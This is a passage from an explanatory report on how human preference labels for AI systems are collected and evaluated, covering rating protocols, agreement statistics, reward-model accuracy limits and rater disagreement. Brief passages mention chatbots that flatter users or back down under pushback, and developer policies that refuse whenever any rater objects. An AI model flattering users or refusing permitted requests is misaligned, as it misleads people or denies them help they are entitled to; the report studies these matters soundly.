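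Discussion can reveal why raters disagree, provided that researchers have already recorded the independent labels. Karpinska and colleagues had two teachers review 60 cases of strong disagreement together. The teachers first rated the stories again without seeing their earlier scores, and in about 20% of cases one of them contradicted her earlier rating. After discussing the disagreements that remained, they reached consensus on 80% of the stories. Some disagreements came from missing background knowledge, and others were about whether slang that suited the story should count as bad grammar. A better instruction could settle the slang question for future raters.

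Having raters discuss their disagreements takes time, and the consensus may reflect who argued better. Averaging scores or taking a majority is faster and treats raters equally, but discards the reasons for the disagreement. In either case, a study should publish the original labels so that readers can combine them differently.

The last step is to report the instructions, raters, exclusions and results in enough detail for someone else to repeat the study. The table compares all these steps with what AI developers have disclosed, mostly in the papers on InstructGPT, Anthropic's early assistant and Llama 2.

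| Step | Controlled study | Common industry practice |
|---|---|---|
| Define the construct | Write a definition and pilot it | Broad terms such as "helpful"; OpenAI and Meta wrote guidelines, while Anthropic left much to the raters |
| Choose the items | Give every system the same items | Customers' prompts or prompts that raters invent |
| Choose the raters | Match their skills to the construct | Crowd workers and contractors, with more credentialed experts recently |
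| Set the sample size | Calculate it from a pilot or earlier data | Large volumes in batches; the basis for current totals is undisclosed |
| Train and test raters | Use practice items and a qualification test | OpenAI tested agreement with researchers; Anthropic looked at writing quality; current tests are largely undisclosed |
| Hide the source | Remove system names | Arena hides them from voters; undisclosed for most current contract work |
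| Randomise the order | Shuffle separately for each rater | Undisclosed for most current contract work |
| Insert repeated and trick items | Mix them into every rater's workload | Anthropic did without gold items; current use is undisclosed |
| Collect independent judgments | Get several per item | Mostly one rater per comparison for InstructGPT; current numbers are undisclosed |
| Settle disagreements | Fix a rule in advance and keep the original labels | Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences; Meta dropped cases where raters preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one |
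| Report everything | Publish instructions, exclusions and agreement | OpenAI and Anthropic gave agreement rates in 2022; what vendors do with removed raters' labels is undisclosed |

A company may use controls such as shuffling answers and repeating items on every project without disclosing them, but outsiders then have no grounds for assuming it does.

### When the protocol changed the result

The translators' rankings differed sharply from WMT's. For English to German, WMT had placed one human translation last of ten, behind all seven machine systems, but the translators who marked errors put it third, ahead of all seven. The translation was a deliberately free paraphrase, and Freitag and colleagues suspect that less expert raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. For Chinese to English, a human translation rose from last of nine to second of ten, while the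 machine system that WMT had ranked second fell to ninth. Across all the Chinese to English systems, the two rankings were negatively correlated.

The new study differed from WMT's evaluation in several ways at once, however. WMT's English–German raters were researchers and translators, so crowd work can't explain the result for that language pair. Its Chinese–English raters were crowd workers, but they compared each translation with a human translation instead of the Chinese original. WMT also averaged fewer than one rating per segment after quality checks, compared with three in the new study.

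To separate these factors, the researchers also had crowd workers and a different group of professionals rate the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. The professionals' rankings mostly agreed with those from error marking. The Chinese–English crowd workers still ranked a machine system first and one of the two human translations seventh. Expertise therefore seems to explain much of the change, although the professionals again gave three ratings per segment and the crowd workers only one.

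The study treats error marking as its "platinum standard", so a low correlation with it shows only that the two methods disagree. The better reason to trust the translators is that they had to mark an error for each lost point, and anyone who reads both languages can check whether the error is there.

Evaluation choices have affected claims about AI progress. In 2018, researchers claimed that their system had reached human parity in Chinese–English translation after finding no significant difference between its translations and a professional's. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* revisited the claim in 2020 and questioned the use of crowd workers and of sentences without their context. A rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice that a name changes halfway through the document. When Freitag and colleagues gave professionals the full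 documents, the best English–German machine system averaged 2.02 error points per segment, compared with 0.75 for the best human translation.

In the story study, crowd workers who saw one story at a time could not reliably tell human writing from GPT-2's. On a five-point scale, they gave GPT-2's stories 3.44 for relevance to the prompt. Karpinska and colleagues ran the same task for human stories on three days, with new workers each day, and the scores were 3.71, 3.71 and 3.46. A researcher who used only the third day's scores would have found almost no difference between human and GPT-2 stories. Teachers gave the human stories 3.82 and GPT-2's 2.54.

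Showing crowd workers a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt side by side closed much of the gap with the teachers. The workers then rated the human stories 3.49 for relevance and GPT-2's 2.70. This is encouraging for preference labels, because raters who choose between two chatbot answers also see them together. But the comparison doesn't help if a rater doesn't read the answers, and both may contain an error she can't recognise.

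The TikTok study shows how well a carefully managed crowd can do. Hakimi and colleagues asked an expert to relabel 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.73, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual crowd workers more than the workers agreed with one another, as one would expect if they understood the task in the same way but made different mistakes.

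The human labelling cost only $416, including platform fees, or about five cents for each of roughly 8,150 judgments. But the evidence comes from one expert and 120 comments, a sample size that leaves a margin of error of about six percentage points. The comments were also short, typically around 14 words, and the raters sorted them into just two categories. Comparing two long answers about a legal problem takes much more reading and knowledge. The result mainly supports using several screened raters and clear questions, and is weaker support for relying on a single rater's choice.

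### Whether published research meets this standard

Academic studies are not always controlled. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes problems encountered in a search for published human evaluations to repeat. The search was part of ReproHum, a project in which about 20 laboratories repeat such studies to learn what makes the results reproducible.

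A team trying to repeat human evaluations found 177 papers from leading NLP venues and kept 116 after removing those that were unsuitable, too expensive to repeat or dependent on specialists such as doctors. Fewer than 5% of the 116 had enough public information for someone to repeat the evaluation. The team contacted every paper's authors and got replies for 39%. Often the person who ran the study had left the university and nobody had kept the files. The team ended up with complete details for experiments from only 15 papers.

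In 59 of the 116 papers, even the number of participants was unclear. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reported more than many academic papers, including the approximate number of raters, how they were screened and how often they agreed. Of the 28 experiments that the team examined closely, 24 gave raters no substantial training, and it was unclear whether the other four did.

*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) describes a project to repeat earlier experiments. The team found flaws in five of the six experiments it chose to repeat and, as the project continued, in every experiment it had selected. Randomisation had failed because it was applied incorrectly, and published figures made systems look better or worse than they were. Some researchers had loaded the wrong system's outputs. One group improvised attention checks and barred raters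 who failed them from further work, but kept their earlier answers. Another used one preferred rater's judgments instead of averaging them all. Thomson and colleagues attribute such problems more to poor execution than to bad design, and note that other researchers rarely check the code or data behind a reported result.

These findings may not represent the whole field. The search excluded costly studies and those with highly specialised raters, which may have been more careful, and authors who didn't reply may differ from those who did. But the team was looking for good candidates for repetition and still found very few.

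The repeats have given mixed results. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of how informative summaries were, in which the repeat gave almost exactly the same results, with all the systems in the same order. In a study of readability, the raters in the repeat gave clearly lower scores but ranked the systems in the same order. In a study of whether rewritten sentences preserved their original meaning, the system that had come first in the original came last in the repeat, and only 6 of 15 pairs of systems kept their order.

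Two laboratories repeated a comparison of two summarisation systems, following a common procedure and using detailed information from the original authors. Only one agreed with the original study about which system was better. With only two raters, using different people can change the result. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites an earlier survey in which 39% of papers had used between one and five raters.

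A controlled design is therefore trustworthy only if the researchers carried it out properly, and the surest way to check is to have someone else repeat it. The ReproHum team eventually stopped trying to copy old experiments exactly. It now standardises and corrects each experiment, has two laboratories run it, and compares their results with each other.

### What control costs in realism

Unlike a user, a trained rater on a fixed task didn't choose the question and has instructions about what to value. She also reads more patiently than many users would. The teachers in the story study spent an average of 70 seconds on each human story and 87 on each GPT-2 story, although no story was longer than 150 words. Someone using a chatbot at work may skim a longer answer in less time. But the user knows what she has already tried, and she can ask a follow-up question or find out whether the advice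 works.

How much a rater's expertise matters depends on what is being judged. A reader who doesn't know Chinese can't notice that a fluent English translation reverses the meaning of the original, so judging accuracy requires a translator. Expertise matters less for judging enjoyment, which is a matter of taste. When Karpinska and colleagues asked the teachers to rate the stories, the teachers agreed no more than chance on how enjoyable the stories were, but more than chance on how relevant they were.

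Fixed definitions can also cause a study to miss new problems. An error scheme written for translation has no category for a chatbot that flatters its user or encourages a bad plan, so raters who follow the scheme will not record either behaviour. Ordinary labelling of real conversations is more likely than a fixed scheme to expose such behaviour, provided raters can write comments and someone reads them.

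Developers can keep some of this realism by sampling prompts from real use, with the users' permission, and controlling only how the answers are judged. They could include the earlier conversation, hide the models' names, shuffle the answers and collect several independent labels for a small share of the items. That would show how far to trust the cheaper labels for that kind of request. Finding out what happened to the user afterwards would still require a trial that measures outcomes.

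## What agreement between raters can and cannot show

When several people judge the same pair of answers, researchers can count how often they agree. This requires no answer key, so agreement is evidence of label quality that is easy to collect. But without an answer key, agreement alone cannot show that the answer people chose is right.

### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. Part of it is luck, since two people who toss coins to choose between A and B will agree on half the pairs.

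Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. If p_a is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

kappa = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Researchers calculate p_e from how often each rater uses each label, assuming that the two raters label independently. If both pick the first answer half the time, p_e is 0.5. OpenAI's 73% agreement then gives a kappa of 0.23 / 0.5 = 0.46, and Anthropic's 63% gives 0.26.

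Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers calculate the expected disagreement from all the raters' labels pooled. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels. On a rating scale, it can also count a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is p_e = 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of one label pooled across raters. It is 0.5 when the labels are balanced and falls towards zero as one label becomes more common.

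The table compares the four measures, assuming a large number of items.

| Two raters' behaviour | Percent agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks the first answer half the time | 73% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Each picks the first answer half the time | 63% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Each calls 90% of answers safe | 84% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Each calls 90% of answers safe without reading them | 82% | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
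| One calls 70% of answers safe, the other 30% | 50% | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

For choices between two shuffled answers, the three corrected measures are usually about the same, because neither position should win much more than half the time. They diverge when one label is much more common, as when raters flag unsafe answers. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, describe three evaluators who classified 57 clinical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Nearly all the trials had randomised individuals, and one evaluator never used the other label.

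AC1 can be misleading when the rare label is the important one, although Zec and colleagues call kappa's behaviour a paradox and suggest always using AC1. In the table's third row, each rater flags 10% of answers as unsafe, but both flag the same answer only 2% of the time. Kappa is low because four in five of each rater's flags are not matched by the other rater. AC1 is high, but it would be nearly as high if both raters flagged 10% of answers at random without reading them.

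Percent agreement can also mislead when it is used to compare different questions. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya et al., 2026), two experts labeled how chatbots respond when a user disputes their answer. The experts agreed 82% of the time on whose authority the chatbot relied on, and 69% of the time on whether it had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim, but the kappas were almost the same, at 0.56 and 0.54.

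Researchers often translate kappa into words, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch, who proposed these bands, acknowledged that they were arbitrary. The bands are also unsuitable for AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

### From agreement to accuracy

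Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and each of two raters finds it with probability p. If their errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. Agreement of 73% means that a single rater is right about 84% of the time, and agreement of 63% means just over 75%. Under these assumptions, raters with a kappa of 0.46 are fairly accurate, even though that kappa sounds poor. Taking a majority vote improves the labels further.

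| Agreement between two raters | One rater is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of eleven is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 84% | 93% | more than 99% |
| 63% | 75% | 85% | 97% |
| 50.5% | 45% | 43% | 37% |

The first two rows are probably too optimistic. Anthropic's 63% is how often raters agreed with researchers, and the two groups may not have been equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, 63% agreement would mean the raters were right only 66% of the time.

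The formula also assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose half the pairs are so obvious that nobody gets them wrong, and the other half are so close that everyone guesses. Raters would agree 75% of the time, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 85%. Their true accuracy would be 75%, and adding raters would not raise it, because a majority vote on the close pairs would still be right only half the time. Real data probably fall between equal difficulty and this extreme split. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates raters who are more likely to err when two answers have similar scores, an assumption it takes from psychology.

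A more serious problem is that the equation has two solutions. Raters agree on 73% of pairs whether they are right 84% of the time or 16% of the time. Choosing the higher figure means assuming that people are usually right, which is not true on some questions.

When each rater is more likely to be wrong than right, adding raters makes the majority label worse, as in the earlier example of a shared misconception. On pairs where one answer is wrong but sounds confident, each rater might choose the correct answer only 45% of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 43% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 37%, as the table's last row shows.

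An overall average can hide this. Suppose 20% of a dataset consists of such pairs, and raters are right 90% of the time on the rest. A single rater is then right 81% of the time and a majority of eleven 87%, so the larger panel looks like an improvement even though it does worse on the misleading pairs. The agreement rate would be 76%, and applying the formula to that rate would imply that a majority of eleven is almost never wrong.

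Agreement can rise when more raters make the same mistake. If only 20% of raters recognize a confidently stated falsehood as false, two raters chosen at random will agree about it 68% of the time. Researchers can detect this only with items whose correct answers are independently known, like those that controlled studies mix in.

### The limit on measured reward-model accuracy

When developers test a reward model on raters' choices that they kept out of training, as Meta did, errors in those labels count against the model even when it is right. If the model picks the better answer with probability m, and the labels are right with probability q, then with independent errors

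measured accuracy = mq + (1 − m)(1 − q)

If 75% of labels are right, a perfect reward model agrees with 75% of them, and one that is right 80% of the time agrees with 65%. Meta reported 63.2% for Llama 2's helpfulness model, which would mean the model was right about 76% of the time if its labels were of that quality. Meta didn't publish an agreement rate that could be used to check this, and many of the closest pairs may not have had a better answer.

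*TamilEOT* (2026), a paper on detecting when a caller speaking Tamil has finished talking, estimates this limit for its own data. From a sample of 197 audio clips, it puts the accuracy of its test labels at 97.1% and notes that a model scoring much higher would have to be agreeing with labelling errors. Its best model scores 86%, so label quality does not yet limit it. One listener produced the 197 gold labels, and the researchers found three errors among them because all seven other labellers had contradicted those labels.

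A reward model can exceed the limit when its errors match the raters', for example when both favour longer answers. Collecting several labels for each test comparison can make the test more trustworthy, but it helps only with errors that raters make independently.

Random errors do little damage in training. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that swapping the chosen and rejected answers in part of the training data barely changed the reward model's accuracy until 30% to 40% of the labels were swapped. As in the earlier example of careless raters, random errors shrink the gap between two answers' scores but usually don't change which answer scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which one does.

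*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which random noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Performance followed much the same trend as it did without noise, although the paper suggests that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise. The noise in both experiments was random, so neither result shows that training can withstand errors that most raters share.

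### Why raters disagree

The calculations so far assume that one answer is better and that anyone who disagrees is wrong. Raters may also disagree because they understood the task differently, or because they want different things from an answer. An agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these causes, but each has to be handled differently.

If raters disagree because someone overlooked an error or clicked carelessly, more independent raters or better-qualified ones will help. If the task was unclear, a bigger panel only shows which interpretation is most popular, so researchers should rewrite the question. When Alnasser and colleagues merged "kept" with "softened" and "dropped" with "replaced", their experts' kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.67. This suggests that the experts had mostly disagreed about how far a chatbot had backed down, which the merged labels no longer record. If raters disagree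 because they have different values, researchers should preserve the disagreement and report it, as with matters of taste.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to find out how common each cause is. They obtained the individual labels for two datasets previously released only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, and four raters compared each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. The original HelpSteer2 release left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

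Raters picked different winners in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference. In 11% and 15% of pairs, respectively, at least one rater on each side thought the answer they picked was significantly better. Weighted kappa, which gives larger disagreements more weight, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32%, and an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%. In one ambiguous HelpSteer2 prompt, the user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. In one answer the chatbot described itself as a robust server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited. Errors in an answer, which raters may miss or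 weigh differently, were a cause in only 14% and 24%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference and not rater error. Their evidence only partly supports this. They inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers being compared, which don't show whether a rater clicked carelessly. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader looking for a reason will usually find one. The researchers' own agreement about the causes was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. But the study does show that treating all disagreement as noise is unsafe.

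Reward models trained in the usual way made little distinction between divisive and uncontroversial pairs. In HelpSteer2, a model trained on combined scores rated the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner, and 1.34 points apart when raters strongly favoured opposite answers. Models trained to predict how much opinions of an answer would vary were not accurate enough to replace asking several people. The best of them gave a divisive pair a higher disagreement score than an uncontroversial one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

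### How much depends on who is asked

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to record who holds which preference. In late 2023, the researchers collected data from 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples meant to match the populations of the UK and the US. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale. The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, to keep length from influencing the ratings.

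The ranking of the models depended on who was rating. Compared with the overall ranking, one model dropped four places among Americans, another dropped seven among people in Asia, and a third gained seven among people in Africa. Even the model the US sample chose most often was the favourite in only 45% of its comparisons.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated choosing one model for everybody based on a small group's ratings. Asking 100 white participants appeared to work better for the US sample as a whole than asking 100 representative participants, even though it left non-white participants worse off.

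PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so some of these differences come from the subjects people raised. Kirk and colleagues balanced the types of conversation and found that people still differed when they asked the same thing, though few asked exactly the same question. The participants were also all English-speaking crowd workers.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset that addresses the problem of prompts with only one rater. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries, and at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. In 44% of comparisons, raters explained their choice, which helps separate a misreading from a difference in values.

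The same team found that a narrow choice of answers can hide disagreement. It surveyed 15,000 people using answers written to express different values, and found that preferences varied widely within every country. But when it asked 21 models for four answers each to everyday prompts, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no answer reflecting traditional values, or none emphasising economic and physical security. If a grieving user would like religious comfort and all four replies are secular, raters may agree on the best of the four, but their agreement doesn't show how they would have rated a religious reply. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised the share of sets with an answer reflecting traditional values from 15% to 60%.

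Most of the disagreement between raters remains after they are divided into demographic groups. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related subjects. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. But alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among men and 0.38 among women, and it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. A developer who used a single opinion to represent each group would still override many of its members.

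Ali and colleagues also trained models on the same ratings combined in different ways. Keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority rating. Some of this gain may come from the larger amount of training data, since there were about three ratings per answer and keeping them all gave the models more examples to learn from.

Forcing raters to pick one winner can also create disagreement where there was little. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable, with three people per prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted more than one answer. For example, if the prompt asked when Malaysia became independent, a rater might accept both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

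The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Raters accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted answers. The raters' written reasons are better evidence that they saw merit in several answers. The study still shows that a forced choice doesn't record when a rater finds both answers acceptable, because the rater has to reject one.

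### A majority label as a decision

When people disagree about values, combining their labels is more like holding an election than taking a measurement. Social choice theory studies how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) apply it to preference labels and explain that theorists judge voting rules partly by principles that make sense without any "ground truth".

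The majority label depends first on who is recruited to rate. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported continued privileges for Bumiputera, the Malay and indigenous population, and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. If three raters were drawn at random from one of these groups and chose between two answers on the subject according to their views, a Malay panel would produce a majority for the privileges about 82% of the time, and an East Malaysian panel would produce a majority for equal treatment about 72% of the time. A developer who stored either result as ground truth would have made a political choice by recruiting those raters.

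The second decision is how to count the rankings. Say raters compare three replies to a grieving user, one religious, one neutral and one secular. Sixty per cent rank them religious, neutral, secular, and 40% rank them neutral, secular, religious. The religious reply beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it wins under majority rule. But Dai and Fleisig cite research showing that standard reward modelling implicitly follows the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. For every 100 raters, the neutral reply gets 140 points, the religious one 120 and the secular one 40, so the neutral reply wins.

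If the developer never generates the secular reply, the religious one wins under both rules, so an option that nobody ranked first can change the outcome. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant alternatives and avoid letting one person dictate the result. Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding that collective decisions are hopeless, because which of these properties matters most depends on the decision.

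Labelling also differs from an election in that each rater sees only a few pairs of responses, which other raters may never see, whereas voters usually all choose among the same candidates. Raters may also not represent the people who will use the model. And because developers often discard the strength of a preference, a mild preference held by 60% of raters can outweigh a serious objection from the other 40%.

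A deployed model has to do something even when raters disagree. It cannot both answer a question and refuse it, and declining to take sides is also a choice that some users will dislike. Developers can reasonably settle the matter by majority vote, which is simple and treats raters equally, without describing the result as correct or deleting the record of who disagreed. Keeping that record would let them choose a policy openly and revisit it later.

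The policy also need not produce the answer most raters prefer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues mention developers who have a model refuse if any rater thinks it should, or ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. The first rule lets the most cautious rater decide and the second will annoy some users, but both are consistent. Evaluations that always pick a winner can penalise models that follow such rules. The team examined the 50 prompts it predicted would be most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge. In 21 of them, some models complied with a request and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred another response in five of those cases.

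Some disagreements also give developers less reason to choose a single behaviour for all users. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets the team studied, and a chatbot can let each user choose between short and long answers. It is harder to let a user setting determine the answer to a question about ethnic privileges, because telling each user what they already believe is itself a policy that people could dispute.

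## Whether raters have a stable preference to report

Two raters who disagree may each hold a firm view. But a single rater can score the same answer highly on Monday and poorly on Thursday, which may mean she has no settled preference to report.

### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to preference labels, and cite Jon Krosnick's later explanation that people do this because they want to be cooperative or don't want to look ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey dramatically changes the distribution of answers. Well-informed people also answer without having an opinion, because they may never have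 thought about the particular question.

Another reason for raters to answer is that supplying labels is their job. Some labelling interfaces let them declare a tie, but liking two answers equally is different from having no view of either. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) lists nine methods for tuning a system to a person's ratings or choices. Only one allows for indifference, and none allows for a person who has no preference. The paper dates from 2022, so newer methods may do better.

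People also form preferences while answering, which Paul Slovic called "the construction of preference" in 1995. In an experiment he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people often chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had turned down. People's choices also depend on whether they read that a treatment has a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate. The political scientist John Zaller's explanation is that people hold many partly conflicting considerations about a subject and answer from whichever come to mind.

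A rater comparing the two replies to the nervous speaker may choose the warm one when she is thinking mainly of sympathy, then the blunt one the next day when she is thinking mainly of brevity. A developer could learn something about her values from both choices, but neither would reliably predict what she chooses next week. She might also pick the blunt reply in a direct comparison but give the warm one a higher score when she sees each reply alone. The result would then depend on whether the developer had asked for choices or scores.

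Raters may also interpret "helpful" differently. As described earlier, repeating the question doesn't reveal this. Psychometricians call the problem measurement non-invariance, and researchers can detect it by interviewing raters about how they understood the question. A model personalised to each rater would represent these different interpretations as different values.

### Guessing what the client wants

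A paid rater can also have a stable preference and not report it. If her job depends on agreeing with reviewers or gold labels, she has reason to choose the answer the guidelines favour over the one she likes. OpenAI selected its InstructGPT raters partly for agreeing with its researchers, and the Project Lily guides describe the style ChatGPT should have. A rater who finds warm replies cloying, but knows the client wants warmth, may choose the warm reply every time. Her labels will pass any test of consistency, and other raters who have read the same guide will agree with her.

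Labels that follow the guidelines suit a developer who wants its policy applied, but not one who treats the labels as evidence of what people prefer. To measure how often the guidelines and raters' own preferences differ, a developer could take a sample of pairs and ask raters which answer they would want themselves and which one the guidelines favour.

There is little direct evidence of such guessing, but there is evidence that people change their labels when they think about what the labels will do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed their responses would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm.

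Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that raters' beliefs about what a system could do also affected their preferences, and that priming could change both. In their example, a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer road. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road, while one who expects mistakes may prefer the longer one, although both want the car to arrive quickly and safely.

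### The same rater and the same answer

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who contradicted themselves in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Because raters rarely see the same item twice, the researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. To find them, they used a language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly the standard deviation of such differences.

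By this test, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent. But both figures may include differences that a perfectly consistent rater could have produced.

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four pairs the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. The researchers' later classification implies that about 106 of the 240 differences went in the direction they considered correct.

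The three pairs that they considered equivalent are a fairer test. In these pairs, 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But even the equivalence of these pairs is debatable, because in one pair about finding weaknesses in an app, one prompt specified that nobody would exploit them and the other asked for detailed steps.

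In PRISM, the answers were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. An appendix gives a much higher inconsistency rate at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. Participants rated up to four answers to each opening message, which makes up to six pairs per conversation and 54,000 in all. If the appendix figure is based on those pairs, it mostly reflects people scoring two different answers differently, which was their task. The claim that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs may have the same problem, since it is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 19.9%.

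The better evidence is 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The researchers sorted these cases by hand.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
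| Measurement artifact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

The greeting's scores differ strikingly, perhaps because the rater saw it beside different replies from other models each time. It could have been the friendliest reply on one occasion and the dullest on another. The three scores also make three pairs, so this one rater may account for three of the 44 cases.

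The sorting gives only limited support to the paper's main concern about contested questions. All 25 non-attitudes involved factual questions or routine exchanges such as greetings and thanks, and only four of the 44 cases involved contested values. The researchers called a case a non-attitude largely because they could think of no preference that anyone might hold about such content, so the finding that greetings produce non-attitudes follows partly from the definition. They acknowledge that the sorting required judgment and that they could not observe what raters were thinking. They also looked only at inconsistent scores, so the 57% share of non-attitudes does not measure how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

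### What removing inconsistent raters would change

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out the least consistent PluriHarms raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. But in the detailed results, the 13 points are how much higher the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts than the less consistent half (13.19 points on average). If both halves supplied similar numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

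Ghafouri and colleagues counted flipped labels by simulating panels of five raters, with a score of 50 dividing harmful from harmless. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent raters changed the majority label on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters changed it on 11. If those 17 prompts are the 18.6%, the analysis covered only about 91 prompts. The paper doesn't compare these changes with the effect of removing half the raters at random, which could also flip some close calls.

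This analysis did not use the 15-point test. For each rater, the researchers took the prompts on one theme, such as child harm, and calculated the variance of her scores, a measure of how spread out they are. They divided it by the variance they would expect from a random selection of her scores:

inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / variance expected at random

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores varied as much within a theme as across all subjects. Most raters averaged below 1, so their ratings were not simply random.

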